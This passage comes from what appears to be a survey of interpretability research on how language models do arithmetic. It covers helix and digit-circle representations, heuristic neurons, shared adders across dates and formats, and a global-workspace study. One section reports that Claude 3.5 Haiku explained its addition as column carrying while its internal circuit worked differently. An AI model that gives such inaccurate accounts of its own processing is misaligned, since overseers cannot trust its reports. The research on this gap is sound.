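$$L_n = A + (B-A)\sum_{k>n} p_k \approx A + \frac{B-A}{Z}\int_n^\infty k^{-(\alpha+1)}\,dk = A + \frac{B-A}{\alpha Z}\,n^{-\alpha}.$$

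The excess loss above the minimum $A$ is therefore proportional to $n^{-\alpha}$. If every quantum takes up the same number of parameters, the excess loss follows the same power law in the number of parameters. For the Pythia language models, Michaud and colleagues measured an exponent of 0.083. At that rate, halving the excess loss takes about 4,000 times as many quanta.

To show that this can happen, they built an artificial task with 500 subtasks of decreasing frequency. In each subtask, the network had to determine whether three particular bits in a string contained an odd number of 1s. Networks learned each subtask rather suddenly, usually the more frequent ones first, while the average loss fell smoothly.

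The evidence from real text is much weaker. Michaud and colleagues grouped 10,000 tokens by which parameters mattered for predicting them in the smallest Pythia model. Many groups corresponded to a recognizable skill, such as continuing a numbered list. Group sizes followed a power law with an exponent of about −1.24, with an uncertainty of at least 0.2, compared with a predicted −1.08. But most tokens improved gradually over several model sizes, so Michaud and colleagues have to assume that each token depends on many quanta. They say their riskiest assumption is probably that everything a model learns is discrete, and other theories also predict power laws without it.

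If the theory is right, the circle algorithm could be one quantum among a great many. A broad system would then contain general algorithms for particular tasks but no unified reasoning across them. But the theory doesn't rule out unified reasoning, because a procedure that helped with many tasks could be a quantum that is used very often.

### Compact parts and fractured wholes

It also matters whether a network stores each skill only once. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025) criticizes the widespread belief that networks' internal representations improve as the networks grow. It proposes that ordinary training tends to produce *fractured entangled representations*, in which information that belongs together is split among redundant pieces (fractured) and functions that should be independent interfere with each other (entangled). For example, a network might count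 apples with one mechanism and coins with another, so getting better at counting apples would not help it count coins. Both mechanisms could give correct answers on every test, so testing would not reveal the split. This remains a hypothesis, and the shared clocks for modular addition are a small-scale counterexample.

Beckmann and Queloz draw a more favourable conclusion from results like these. They hold that understanding means grasping how things are connected, and they distinguish three kinds in language models. A model has conceptual understanding if it uses a single internal feature to represent different descriptions of the same thing, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. It understands the state of the world if it connects such features into facts and tracks changes. It has principled understanding if it replaces memorized facts with a compact circuit that connects them. Grokking is the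 first sign they cite that training to predict can produce more than imitation, and they use it to argue against the view that language models resemble Block's table.

The modular adder fits the third description, since one mechanism connects thousands of sums. Whether this counts as understanding depends on what else one requires. The adder handles new pairs but not a changed modulus, whereas a person who understands remainders can handle both.

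Beckmann and Queloz argue that compact circuits coexist with heuristics and memorized text in language models rather than replacing them, and that one should ask which mechanisms a model uses for a given task. Varma and colleagues likewise expect large models to contain many circuits that differ widely in efficiency and speed of learning. The sharp change in modular addition depended on a gap between an efficient general method and an inefficient memorizing one, with nothing in between.

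## How language models add two numbers

Unlike the small networks that learned modular addition, a language model learns to add from sums scattered through ordinary text. *Addition in Four Movements* (2025) divides research on what such models learn into two camps, one that finds algorithms and one that finds heuristics. Much of the evidence on both sides comes from the same two models, GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, which are small and open enough for researchers to examine neuron by neuron.

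Nikankin and colleagues, who argue for heuristics, also examined Llama3-70B and Llama3-8B, and report mainly on Llama3-8B. Their prompts had four tokens: a number, an operator, another number and an equals sign. Most prompts used numbers from 0 to 300. Each answer was a single token, so the model had to produce it in one step. To isolate the parts of the model that produce correct answers, they used only prompts that it completed correctly.

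### From the question to the answer

Activation patching showed that Llama3-8B adds two numbers in a fairly simple sequence of steps. The first layer adds details to the representation of each number. One of its neurons responds to numbers above 100, for example, and another to numbers that end in 8. A few *attention heads*, the components that move information between positions, then copy the two numbers and the operator to the final position, after the equals sign. The middle and late layers produce the answer there. Probe results are consistent with this account, since probes could read the answer reliably only at the final position and only from about layer 16 of 32.

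This circuit had an average faithfulness of 0.96 across addition, subtraction, multiplication and division, so it accounts for nearly all of the model's performance on these prompts. Six attention heads were enough for every operation except multiplication, which needed 20. Nikankin and colleagues also ranked the neurons in each middle and late layer by their effect on the answer, and found that the top 200 in each, about 1.5 percent, were enough. Any two operations shared only 54 percent of their important neurons on average, so the researchers analysed each operation separately.

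### How the answer 158 wins

If $h_n$ is the activation of neuron $n$, one of the top 200 in its layer, and $v_n(r)$ is how much it favours the number $r$, these neurons together give $r$ the score

$$\text{score}(r) = \sum_n h_n\, v_n(r).$$

For "226 − 68 =", one neuron in layer 24 is active because the result lies between 150 and 180, and it slightly raises the model's scores for numbers in that range. Other kinds of rules that the researchers found could then narrow the range to the answer. A rule for results that end in 8 would favour 158, 168 and 178, and a rule for results with a 5 in the tens place would pick out 158 from these. In the model, many more neurons contribute, each only a little.

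Nikankin and colleagues examined many activation patterns by eye and listed the types of heuristic they found. Most types concern a range of values, a remainder (such as numbers that leave 2 when divided by 5) or a pattern of digits, and can apply to the result or to one of the numbers in the question. Neurons of one type respond when the two numbers are equal, and in subtraction they can favour 0. Another type, found only in division, favours a few unrelated answers. Some neurons that respond to only one of the two numbers don't favour plausible answers, and seem to prepare information for later layers.

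A program then matched neurons to types. For a rule that applies to 5,000 of the possible prompts, for example, the program takes the 5,000 on which a neuron is most active or, if the rule is about results, the 5,000 on which the neuron most raises the right answer's score. If the rule applies to at least 60 percent of those prompts, the neuron gets that label. A neuron can have several labels, and 91 percent of the 3,200 top neurons for each operation received at least one.

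The figure is weaker evidence than it seems because the same threshold applies to broad and narrow rules. The rule "the first number is even" covers half of all prompts, so a neuron unrelated to evenness would match it on about half of them by chance. A rule that covers a range of 30 results is much harder to match by chance. The program also had many rules to try on each neuron, and the researchers could only estimate the number of false matches by hand.

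### Removing the rules

Ablation gives better evidence that the labels are meaningful. When Nikankin and colleagues switched off all the neurons of one type, accuracy on prompts to which the rule applied fell from 95 percent by an average of 29 percentage points. It fell less on other prompts. Accuracy may not have fallen further because several unrelated rules support each answer, so the others can often make up for a missing one. In another test, they worked out which rules should apply to a single prompt and removed the neurons that best fitted those rules. This reduced accuracy far more than removing the same number of neurons whose labels did not apply. The labels can therefore be used to predict which neurons a given sum depends on.

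Surprisingly, in a comparison of 50 prompts the model answered correctly and 50 it answered incorrectly, the second group had more matching neurons on average, so a shortage of rules does not seem to explain the mistakes. Total support for the right answer was lower in that group, either because neurons that should have been active were not, or because they favoured the right number too weakly. The difference was slight, however, so it leaves much about the errors unexplained.

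Pythia-6.9B has public snapshots from throughout its training, so Nikankin and colleagues could also trace how the rules developed. They started at step 23,000 of 143,000, the earliest snapshot they examined that did arithmetic reasonably well. The final rules accumulated gradually from there, without a late switch like the one in the modular addition network. On average, the final rules already present in a snapshot accounted for 79 percent of the total contribution of its heuristics. Removing 25 matching neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero at every stage, which makes it unlikely that the heuristics replaced an earlier method.

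Even after training, though, Pythia got only 30 percent of the additions and 4 percent of the subtractions right. It got 75 percent of the divisions right, but that score overstates its ability because about half of the division prompts have the answer 0. A stronger model might develop differently during training.

### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, argue that GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B use a version of the clock method that small networks use for modular addition. They looked first at how GPT-J represents single numbers. Part of its activity rises steadily with the number, and part repeats every 2, 5 or 10 numbers. A line combined with a circle makes a helix, like a spiral staircase, and their formula combines one line with several circles:

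$$\text{helix}(a) = C\,B(a)^{\top}$$
$$B(a) = \left[a,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_1},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_1},\ \dots,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_k},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_k}\right].$$

Each $T$ is a *period*, the number of steps in one full turn. With the four periods 2, 5, 10 and 100, $B(a)$ contains nine values. The fitted matrix $C$ converts these values into a pattern of activity in the model.

To add 47 and 38, the model would add their angles on each circle. On the circle of period 10, 47 is at 0.7 of a turn and 38 is at 0.8. These add up to 1.5 turns, which ends halfway around the circle, at the position of numbers ending in 5. On the circle of period 100, 0.47 and 0.38 of a turn add up to 0.85, the position of 85. This method has no separate carrying step because the angle on the circle of period 100 depends on the whole number, not only on its tens digit.

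As in the small networks, several circles leave more room for error than one. Kantamneni and Tegmark tested a simpler scheme by fitting a straight line to GPT-J's representations of numbers. The line fitted almost perfectly ($R^2 = 0.997$), but adding positions along it gave the right answer for fewer than 20 percent of sums up to 100. GPT-J gets more than 80 percent of these right.

### Does GPT-J use the helix?

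Kantamneni and Tegmark tested whether the helix does more than fit the activity. They ran GPT-J on a sum with the wrong first number, replaced the activity for that number with the helix's prediction for the right one, and measured how much the score of the right answer rose. The helix raised it by 7.21, compared with 8.34 for the real activity for the right number, 6.13 for the nine directions in which the real activity varied most, and 3.09 for a polynomial with nine powers of $a$. The helix also worked on numbers left out of the fitting, but had no effect when fitted to numbers in shuffled order. Erasing the helix from the model's activity did about as much damage as erasing all the activity at that point.

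They then followed the helix through the layers. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, bring the helices for the two numbers to the final position. Layers 14 to 18 build the helix for the sum, and layers 19 to 27 convert it into scores for possible answers. This division is based on evidence that neurons up to layer 18 respond mainly to the two original numbers, while later neurons respond mainly to the sum and act more directly on the output. About 1 percent of GPT-J's neurons (4,587) are enough to complete 80 percent of the prompts. When the researchers replaced the input to each of these neurons with a fitted combination of straight lines and waves, the model kept roughly 75 percent of the performance it had with the real inputs.

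Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that the middle layers perform the rotation using the angle-addition formulas, but they could not isolate that computation. The experiments show that the model has the angles of the two numbers beforehand and the angle of the sum afterwards, but not how it gets from one to the other. In Llama3.1-8B, the helix for the sum also explained less than in the other two models, and they think it likely that this model uses a modified method.

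The two papers also observed GPT-J under different conditions. Kantamneni and Tegmark used numbers from 0 to 99 and added an instruction to output only a number, and GPT-J got 80.5 percent of the sums right. Nikankin and colleagues used numbers up to 300 without an instruction, and it got 23 percent right. GPT-J might use a unified method for small numbers and a mix of heuristics for large ones, but neither paper tests this.

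### A separate circle for each digit

Levy and Geva (2025), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, also found circles, but with one for each digit of a number. They trained probes on Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B to read each digit as a position on a circle, then combined the digits into a number. This method recovered every digit for 91 percent of the numbers the probes had not seen in Llama and 92 percent in Mistral. Probes for other bases mostly stayed below 20 percent, though base 5 reached about 70 percent. Probes that used a single circle for the whole number almost never recovered its exact value.

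Levy and Geva tested whether Llama uses these circles by giving it prompts such as "375 + 0 =" and moving one digit halfway round its circle, which should turn 375 into 325. The model produced exactly the intended number in 10 to 15 percent of cases, depending on the digit, and came close in about half. A similar intervention based on a straight line gave the exact number less than 1 percent of the time. They conclude that the circles matter, but that the model may also hold the number in other forms.

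The circle for the units digit is the same as the helix's circle of period 10. The tens digit could be represented on a digit circle, where 47 and 40 share the position for 4, or on a circle of period 100, where they are 0.07 of a turn apart. Adding the tens digits of 47 and 38 gives only 7, so a model with only digit circles would also need to add the carried 1. Probes that output whole digits can't easily distinguish these arrangements, since an angle on the period-100 circle also determines the tens digit.

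Levy and Geva also give a strong argument against memorization. Llama 3 8B adds seven two-digit numbers correctly about half the time. There are around 10<sup>14</sup> such problems, far more than its training text could contain.

Its mistakes on such sums are mostly exact multiples of 10 or 100. GPT-J's errors on two-number sums are similar, with 46 percent of its wrong answers too low by ten and 28 percent too high by ten. Answers that were ten too low were no more common when the sum required a carry, which suggests that forgotten carries don't explain them. Kantamneni and Tegmark therefore suspect that the errors arise in the step that turns the helix into an answer. Their account explains the errors well, because numbers ten apart share a position on three of the four circles. A bag of heuristics explains them too, since removing one rule in the earlier example of 47 + 38 left 75 tied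 with the correct answer, 85.

### Do the two accounts conflict?

A neuron that is active when the sum ends in 8 fits both accounts. Nikankin and colleagues treat it as a remembered rule about remainders or digits, while Kantamneni and Tegmark treat it as marking one position on a circle of period 10, with other neurons marking the rest. Many of the heuristic labels can be read both ways, since a rule about the last digit repeats every 10 numbers and a rule about the tens digit repeats every 100. In *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) applied the same labels to neurons in Llama-3-8B that matter for addition however the question is written. About 1,400 of some 2,300 labels concerned the remainder or digit pattern of the result, and 387 concerned its range.

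Nikankin and colleagues had already called earlier evidence that models represent numbers with repeating features "only a partial view". Some of the neurons they studied support this assessment. One that matters for subtraction in Llama3-8B responds more to multiples of 8, which fits none of the periods 2, 5, 10 and 100. A neuron that followed only the circle of period 100 would respond to results around 65 and 265 as well as 165, so a rule for 150 to 180 needs additional information. The line in the helix might supply it, but nobody has shown that it does.

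How the neurons are organized is still in dispute. The rules in a bag of heuristics need not fit together, whereas in a rotation, neurons with the same period jointly produce an angle, and the same relation holds for every pair of numbers.

An experiment could test whether the model rotates or uses a collection of separate rules. Researchers would turn the first number by three steps on the circle of period 10, leave everything else alone, and measure the angle of the sum on that circle in later layers. If the model rotates, the sum should also turn by three steps, whatever the two numbers are. Turning the first number by half a step, to a position that belongs to no whole number, should turn the sum by half a step. If the model uses separate rules, the effect should be uneven, large for pairs that several rules cover and small or erratic for others. Researchers should measure the angle as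 well as the final answer, because errors in reading the angle could hide a rotation if they checked only the answer.

### What newer work adds

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, came closest to this experiment. They found that 28 neurons in layer 18 of Llama-3.1-8B, about 0.2 percent of that layer's neurons, account for most of the layer's contribution to addition. Switching them off reduced accuracy from 95 to 24 percent. Switching off all the other neurons in the layer reduced it only to 86 percent, with most of the losses on sums of two large numbers.

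The 28 neurons fall into groups with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. Each neuron pushes the model's activity in a fixed direction on the circle for its period. A single neuron's push rarely points at the answer, but the combined push of a group does. Two neurons track whether the sum is odd or even, and without them the model gives more probability to neighbouring numbers that should be ruled out. Either of these two could pass for a simple heuristic, because researchers can see its role in the larger arrangement only by looking at the whole group.

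Feucht and colleagues also set the angles of the sum directly to those of another number, and the model's answers shifted to that number. They had to make the new signal ten times as strong as the original, which suggests that later layers also use other information. The intervention shows that the model uses the angles, but it doesn't test the rotation because it changed the sum rather than one of the numbers being added.

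This is good evidence that the rules in at least one layer are more orderly than "bag" implies. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) calls the circuit a "truly general and reliable algorithm". That seems too strong for a mechanism that Feucht and colleagues tested on numbers up to 100, in a model that got one sum in 20 wrong. The circuit applies one method across a limited range, as the clock does in the small networks.

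Other studies found evidence that models work with individual digits. Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Arithmetic*, identified separate groups of neurons for the units, tens and hundreds, and could change one digit of the answer by intervening on its group. *The Shape of Addition* (2026), which studied sums of several numbers, found that a model's internal states cluster by the digit it is about to write, and that each cluster divides further by the carry from the column to the right. A model that writes its answer digit by digit seems to need something like the carry that the large circle makes unnecessary.

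### Short sums in small models

Researchers chose the categories in all these studies. Nikankin and colleagues defined their heuristic types by looking for patterns that made sense to them, and found none they could name in 9 percent of the top neurons. Kantamneni and Tegmark included the period of 100 partly because people count in tens. Their evidence for a period of 2 in GPT-J's representation of numbers appeared when they analysed 360 numbers and disappeared when they analysed 361, though later tests showed that the model does use that period.

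The models are also small or old by current standards. GPT-J dates from 2021, and most of the others have about 8 billion parameters. There is a little evidence from a commercial system, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) reports that Llama 3.1 8B Instruct has neurons for the units digit and the tens digit of a sum, and that earlier research found the same kinds of features in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Similar features could still be part of either a bag of rules or a rotation.

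Most of the experiments used numbers that fit in one token, which for Llama 3 means numbers below 1,000. Column addition requires access to separate digits, so Nikankin and colleagues accept that models that split numbers into single digits might work differently. Mistral 7B splits numbers this way, and Levy and Geva found the same digit circles in it. Baeumel and colleagues also found their digit groups in both kinds of model. These findings suggest that how a model represents numbers doesn't depend much on how the text is split into tokens, but they don't settle how the model combines the numbers.

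The models in these experiments had to answer at once, but models now often write out their working first. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) tested three versions of Olmo-3-7B, from successive stages of training, on sums of two-, four- and six-digit numbers. All three did about equally well when given the same written working, and working written by the most fully trained version helped all of them. At least some of the benefit of the extra training therefore came from writing more useful working, rather than from making better use of it. Written working can also hold the digit and the carry for each column, as the loop in the 200-entry adder does.

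## One addition mechanism used for many tasks

A language model that adds by heuristics might use the same heuristics wherever it needs a sum, or it might learn separate sets for digits, dates and word problems. Experiments on bare arithmetic problems such as "226 − 68 =" can't distinguish these possibilities, because every problem has the same form. In March 2025, Anthropic researchers published a study that traced part of the addition mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's commercial models, across quite different kinds of text.

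### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

The researchers worked with *features* instead of single neurons. A feature is a pattern of activity, often spread over many neurons, that responds to something recognizable, such as a number ending in 9. They measured each feature on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 to find out what it responds to. They then traced which features activated which others between the question and the answer.

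Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 along two parallel paths. The first path estimates the sum. A feature for adding a number near 57 activates one for adding something near 36 to something near 60, which activates a feature for sums near 92. The second path computes only the last digit, but exactly. A feature for numbers ending in 9 leads to one for adding a 6 and a 9, which leads to a feature for sums ending in 5. The number ending in 5 that is closest to 92 is 95, so the two paths together give the right answer.

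The researchers call the features in the middle of each path lookup-table features, because they link a property of the two numbers to a property of the sum. The 6-and-9 feature is in effect one entry from the table of single-digit sums that children memorize. Column addition uses the same entry and then carries the 1, whereas Claude 3.5 Haiku gets the tens digit from its estimate. The estimate doesn't have to be precise, since anything between 90 and 100 would pick out 95. A worse estimate would produce an answer off by exactly ten, the most common mistake Kantamneni and Tegmark found in GPT-J.

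When the researchers asked the model how it had got 95, it wrote that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1 and added the tens. But its internal activity showed the same two paths as before. The researchers explain that the model learned to describe addition from people's written explanations, while training shaped its actual method separately. A model's account of its own arithmetic is therefore poor evidence of how it adds.

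### The 6-and-9 feature in other texts

The researchers also found ordinary text that activated the 6-and-9 feature without posing an explicit addition problem. One example was a table of astronomical measurements. The previous measurements had each lasted 38 or 39 minutes and the next began at minute 6, so the model predicted that it would end at minute 45. Another example was a table in which costs rose by nearly the same amount in each row.

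The feature was also active in academic citations. One was for volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, founded in 1960. If a journal publishes one volume a year, a volume's year is its number plus the year before the journal was founded, here 36 + 1959 = 1995. Just before the year in this citation, the model combined five of the features it uses for plain sums with two groups of features about the journal, one for journals founded around 1960 and one for journals founded in years ending in 0.

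To check that the 6-and-9 feature contributed to the date, the researchers replaced it with the feature for adding a 9 and a 9. The predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998, as expected, since 9 + 9 ends in 8. The feature therefore performs the same addition in a citation as in a sum.

The model can use the result of the same lookup as a final answer or as an intermediate step. The features for 4 + 5 normally push the model towards writing 9, but 9 would be wrong in a line of code that checks the value of (4 + 5) * 3. There, other features indicate that the expression has a further step. Later parts of the model then multiply the 9 by 3, and the model correctly writes 27.

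The study doesn't explain how the model recognizes that a citation calls for addition, or how it finds the numbers to add. These steps may be harder than the addition itself. The model could have a separate narrow rule for each kind of text, with each rule passing its numbers to one shared adder.

### Six months after August

Months repeat every 12, and earlier research found that language models represent them in a circle. A model could therefore find the month six months after August by rotating halfway around that circle, much as the small network in the modular addition experiments adds numbers by rotation.

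According to Feucht and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B finds the month six months after August by computing 8 + 6 = 14, since August is the eighth month, and then converting 14 to February. It adds with the same number circles that it uses for ordinary sums, including those with periods 2, 5 and 10. The numbers 2 and 14 would share a position on a circle of period 12, but they have different positions on the circle of period 5.

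To test this, Feucht and colleagues identified the directions in the model's activity that carry the sum, then copied the activity in those directions from one prompt to another. When they copied it from "6 + 8 =" into a question about months, the model tended to answer February. For months, such transfers produced the expected answer about as often as the model normally answers correctly. For days of the week and hours, they did so at least 40 percent of the time.

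Feucht and colleagues also made the transfer in the other direction, from questions about months into ordinary sums. Copying from the August question should make the model output 14. Across all the month questions, the model gave the expected number in over 60 percent of cases, counting answers that were exactly 100 too high, such as 114. It never answered with a month. The researchers suggest that the extra hundred appears because questions about months never require a hundreds digit, so the model leaves it unspecified. The transfers also distinguished 9 from 21, although both correspond to September, which a mechanism that worked only with a circle of 12 could not have done.

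The tasks also share neurons. Of the 28 neurons in layer 18 that account for most of that layer's contribution to addition, 16 are important for months and 15 for days of the week. Of the 26 neurons important for hours, 25 are among those 28. One neuron responds in the same way to seven months after June and seven hours after 06:00. It also responds to seventeen hours after 16:00, because its activity repeats every ten numbers.

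This division into two steps helps explain the model's mistakes. When the number of months, days or hours to add was no more than one full cycle, Llama-3.1-8B correctly answered 82 percent of questions about months, 92 percent about days and 97 percent about hours. Most errors occurred when the answer passed the end of the cycle, as in two months after December. When the researchers copied activity from month questions the model had got wrong, such as twenty months after October, the correct sum (here 30) still appeared in 63 percent of cases. The model had often added correctly and then failed to convert the sum to a month. Feucht and colleagues did not study how the conversion works, so it could be anything from a short list of stored pairs to a general method for subtracting 12.

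They also changed answers by setting the number circles directly, using probes trained only on ordinary sums. Four months after March, for instance, corresponds to the sum 7, so setting the circles to 6 should change the answer from July to June. This worked across all the tasks but, as with ordinary sums, only with a signal ten times as strong as the original. The transfers between prompts needed no amplification, so they are better evidence that the tasks share a mechanism.

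Feucht and colleagues warn that other models may work differently. They also tested only questions that count forwards, and a model might need other parts to find the month four months before July.

### Digits, words and code

Two other studies from 2026 tested whether a model uses the same neurons when a calculation is written in a different form. Naganna and colleagues gave three Llama models the same calculations as symbols, word problems and Python code. Accuracy varied considerably between forms. For multiplications with answers below 1,000, Llama-3-8B got 97 percent right in code, 75 percent in symbols and 65 percent in word problems.

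For each form, they ranked the neurons in the later layers by their effect on the answer. The three rankings agreed most closely on the top 50 to 100 neurons in each layer. Lower-ranked neurons tended to matter for only one or two forms. Averaging out the shared neurons badly damaged the model's arithmetic in all three forms, while doing the same to an equal number of random neurons had little effect.

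Naganna and colleagues then collected calculations that the model got wrong when they were written in symbols but right when they were written in code or as a word problem. They copied the activity of the shared neurons from the successful run into the failed one. With about 50 neurons per layer, this corrected more than 97 percent of the additions and subtractions and 80 to 85 percent of the multiplications. Copying the activity of random neurons corrected almost none. They conclude that the failures mostly came from wrong activity in a shared circuit, not from using a different circuit.

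The 97 percent figure shows that the model expresses the answer through the same neurons in each form, because otherwise the copied activity would have had no useful effect. It is weaker evidence that the model also calculates the answer in the same way. Some of the copied neurons push the model directly towards a particular number, so copying them may simply have transferred the finished answer from the successful run.

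De Varda, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning*, found much less sharing. They tested 13 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters on 2,000 additions and subtractions. Each problem appeared in digits and in English, Spanish and Italian words, for example "forty-four plus twenty-two equals". For each model and format, they identified the 1 percent of neurons that contributed most to the model's answers. They measured each word format's overlap with the digit circuit by dividing the number of neurons in both sets by the number in either.

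| Format | Median accuracy | Average overlap with the digit circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Digits | 87.4% | – |
| English words | 36.4% | 0.145 |
| Spanish words | 17.9% | 0.078 |
| Italian words | 6.8% | 0.069 |

Two random sets of this size would have an overlap of about 0.005, so even the Italian circuits share far more with the digit circuits than expected by chance. Models with more overlap also tended to be more accurate. The correlation was 0.75 for English, 0.58 for Spanish and 0.47 for Italian, though the Italian result could be due to chance. With only 13 models, some other difference, such as their size, might explain part of the relationship.

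Comparisons within a single model avoid that problem. In nearly every model, the more strongly a problem engaged the digit circuit, the more likely the model was to answer correctly. Answers were almost always wrong when the circuit was hardly engaged, but the model also made many mistakes when it was strongly engaged, so other steps must also be able to fail. De Varda and colleagues confirmed the pattern by copying activity into the circuit and measuring how much this changed the model's preferred answer. In tests on Llama-3.1-8B, however, the model's uncertainty about the first token of its answer predicted success about as well as circuit engagement did in English, and clearly better in Spanish and Italian.

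The two studies are compatible because they looked for circuits in different samples. Naganna and colleagues used only calculations that the model got right, whereas de Varda and colleagues averaged over many failures. A model can have a shared adder and still often fail to use it. A further test by de Varda and colleagues on Llama-3.1-8B supports this explanation. When they chose samples in which 80 percent of answers were correct in every format, the circuit from any one format helped predict success in all the others.

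The failures may happen before the model starts adding. To add "cuarenta y cuatro" and "veintidós", a model has to assemble the numbers 44 and 22 from several tokens and pass them on in a form its addition mechanism can use. Neither study tested this step directly, but an error there could explain why a model solves 44 + 22 and fails on the same sum in Spanish, even if it has no separate rules for Spanish sums.

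### Related tasks share more neurons

Sums, dates and code all use numbers, so reuse among them may not extend to other kinds of task. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026) compared 46 tasks in six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters. The tasks covered language, formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and code), physical reasoning and social reasoning. In the human brain, each of these relies mainly on a different network of regions.

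For each task, Han and colleagues wrote pairs of problems that differed in one detail, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16. They identified the 0.1 percent of neurons that contributed most to the difference between the two answers. The overlap in these neurons averaged 12.9 percent between tasks in the same domain and 3.0 percent between tasks in different domains. Different forms of arithmetic used many of the same neurons, and arithmetic shared more with code than with physical reasoning. When they grouped the tasks by overlap alone, the groups closely matched the four domains.

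They also disrupted the neurons important for one task and tested the model on the others. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9 percentage points on tasks in the same domain, compared with 2.5 points on tasks in other domains. The contrast was sharpest for language, where the disruption lowered accuracy by 20.4 points on other language tasks and by less than half a point on tasks in other domains. For social reasoning, the losses were 7.9 points within the domain and 2.0 outside it.

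Tasks in the same domain also share vocabulary, which could produce some of this grouping. Han and colleagues therefore examined GPT-2, an older model that represents word meanings but could not do the reasoning tasks. Its neurons separated language from everything else but did not separate the three kinds of reasoning. This suggests that the finer groups depend on how the stronger models solve the problems.

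Models might develop such groups as a compromise between sharing parts, which saves parameters, and keeping them separate, which reduces interference. For example, a model reading a detective story may have to deduce who had the opportunity, infer the suspects' motives and work out the path of a bullet. If the same neurons handled all three, their signals could get mixed up, and training that improved one ability could damage another. Han and colleagues favour this explanation but did not test it.

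The results are evidence against a completely separate set of rules for each task, and also against a single set of neurons that does all the reasoning. But the method could have missed some general procedures, because it looks for neurons whose activity changes between two versions of a problem. If a model used the same neurons to plan its steps on every task, and they were equally active for 86 + 15 and 86 + 16, the method would not find them. The study also examined only neurons, not the attention heads that move information between them.

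### A shared place for intermediate results

Specialized parts can work together if they use a common format for their results. In neuroscience, global workspace theory proposes that many specialized brain processes run in parallel without a person's awareness, and that a small part of their results enters a shared workspace that other processes can use. Gurnee and colleagues (2026) argue in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* that Anthropic's Claude models have developed a similar arrangement.

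They looked for internal activity that a model could put into words, even if it was not about to do so. If $h_{\ell,t}$ is the model's activity at layer $\ell$ and token $t$, a small change to it affects the final layer at the same token and at later ones. Gurnee and colleagues averaged this effect over 1,000 texts:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \qquad t' \ge t.$$

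The matrix $J_\ell$ converts activity in the middle of the model into a list of words that this activity tends to make the model say, now or later. Each word has its own direction in the activity at each layer. Gurnee and colleagues call combinations of a small number of these directions, usually no more than 25, the *J-space*.

In one experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was told to work out 3² − 2 silently while it copied a sentence about an old painting. Its output contained only the sentence, but partway through the copying, its middle layers showed the intermediate result, "nine", and later layers showed the answer, "seven".

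The J-space accounts for at most 10 percent of the variation in the model's activity, but it strongly influences what the model reports. When Sonnet 4.5 had to think of a sport and name it, replacing the direction for "soccer" with the one for "rugby" made it answer "rugby". The researchers also split the full representations of such concepts into a part inside the J-space, which accounted for 6 to 7 percent of the variation, and a part outside it. Swapping the part inside put the new concept among the model's five most likely answers in 59 percent of trials, compared with 5 percent when they swapped the part outside with equal strength.

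Different processes can use the same content. In Anthropic's example, once the concept of France is active in the J-space, the model can use it to find the country's capital, currency or continent. When the J-space was suppressed, the model still wrote fluently and recalled simple facts, but it had trouble with more complex reasoning. Cyc's specialized reasoners shared their partial results in a comparable way.

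Tasks could share a store for results and still use separate methods of reasoning. If suppressing the store harms many tasks, it may be because separate procedures have lost their inputs rather than because the model has lost a general reasoner. The study's method also works best for concepts that fit in a single token, so it gives an incomplete picture. Gurnee and colleagues don't claim that the models fully reproduce the brain's workspace. A language model has no clearly separate input processors, and it shares information within a single pass through the layers, without the loops that the theory assigns to the brain.

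The evidence comes mainly from Anthropic's own models, though it has had some outside scrutiny. In their commentary *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), the neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache note that the report changed, partly in response to their questions, while they were discussing it with one of the researchers.

The workspace and the specialized neurons could well coexist, because neurons that each serve one domain can still read from and write to a common format. Nobody has yet shown this in a single model, since Han and colleagues studied open models and Gurnee and colleagues studied Claude.

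### Narrow rules with many uses

An entry in a complete table of sums covers one pair of numbers, while the 6-and-9 feature covers 200 of the 10,000 pairs from 0 to 99. The feature also applies to times, costs and publication dates. The rule is still very narrow, because it only gives the last digit of one kind of sum. It is useful for many tasks because the rest of the model can send it numbers from many sources and use the result in many ways.

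A model can therefore use the same narrow rule in many different tasks. Evidence that a model adds with heuristics is little help in determining whether it has separate heuristics for each task. For addition, the evidence favours shared parts, unlike in the fractured network described earlier, which would count apples with one mechanism and coins with another. When tasks share an adder, improving it can help with dates and word problems as well as sums, and a fault in it can affect them all.

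## Othello boards and Manhattan streets: world models or separate rules

A taxi driver can learn a city as a list of routes or as a map. The driver would have to add a new route to the list for every trip, but can use the same map for any trip, even when a road is closed. Like the shared adder, the map has many uses, but it represents a whole domain instead of a single operation. A *world model* is an internal representation of a domain's state and structure that a system uses to produce its outputs. For a taxi, the state is its current intersection and its destination, and the structure is the network of streets.

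Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, take two criteria for a world model from the philosophical literature. The parts of the representation must relate to one another as the parts of the domain do, and the system must use the representation. A rule such as "after two turns north, west is usually possible" may predict the next turn quite well, but it doesn't represent the streets.

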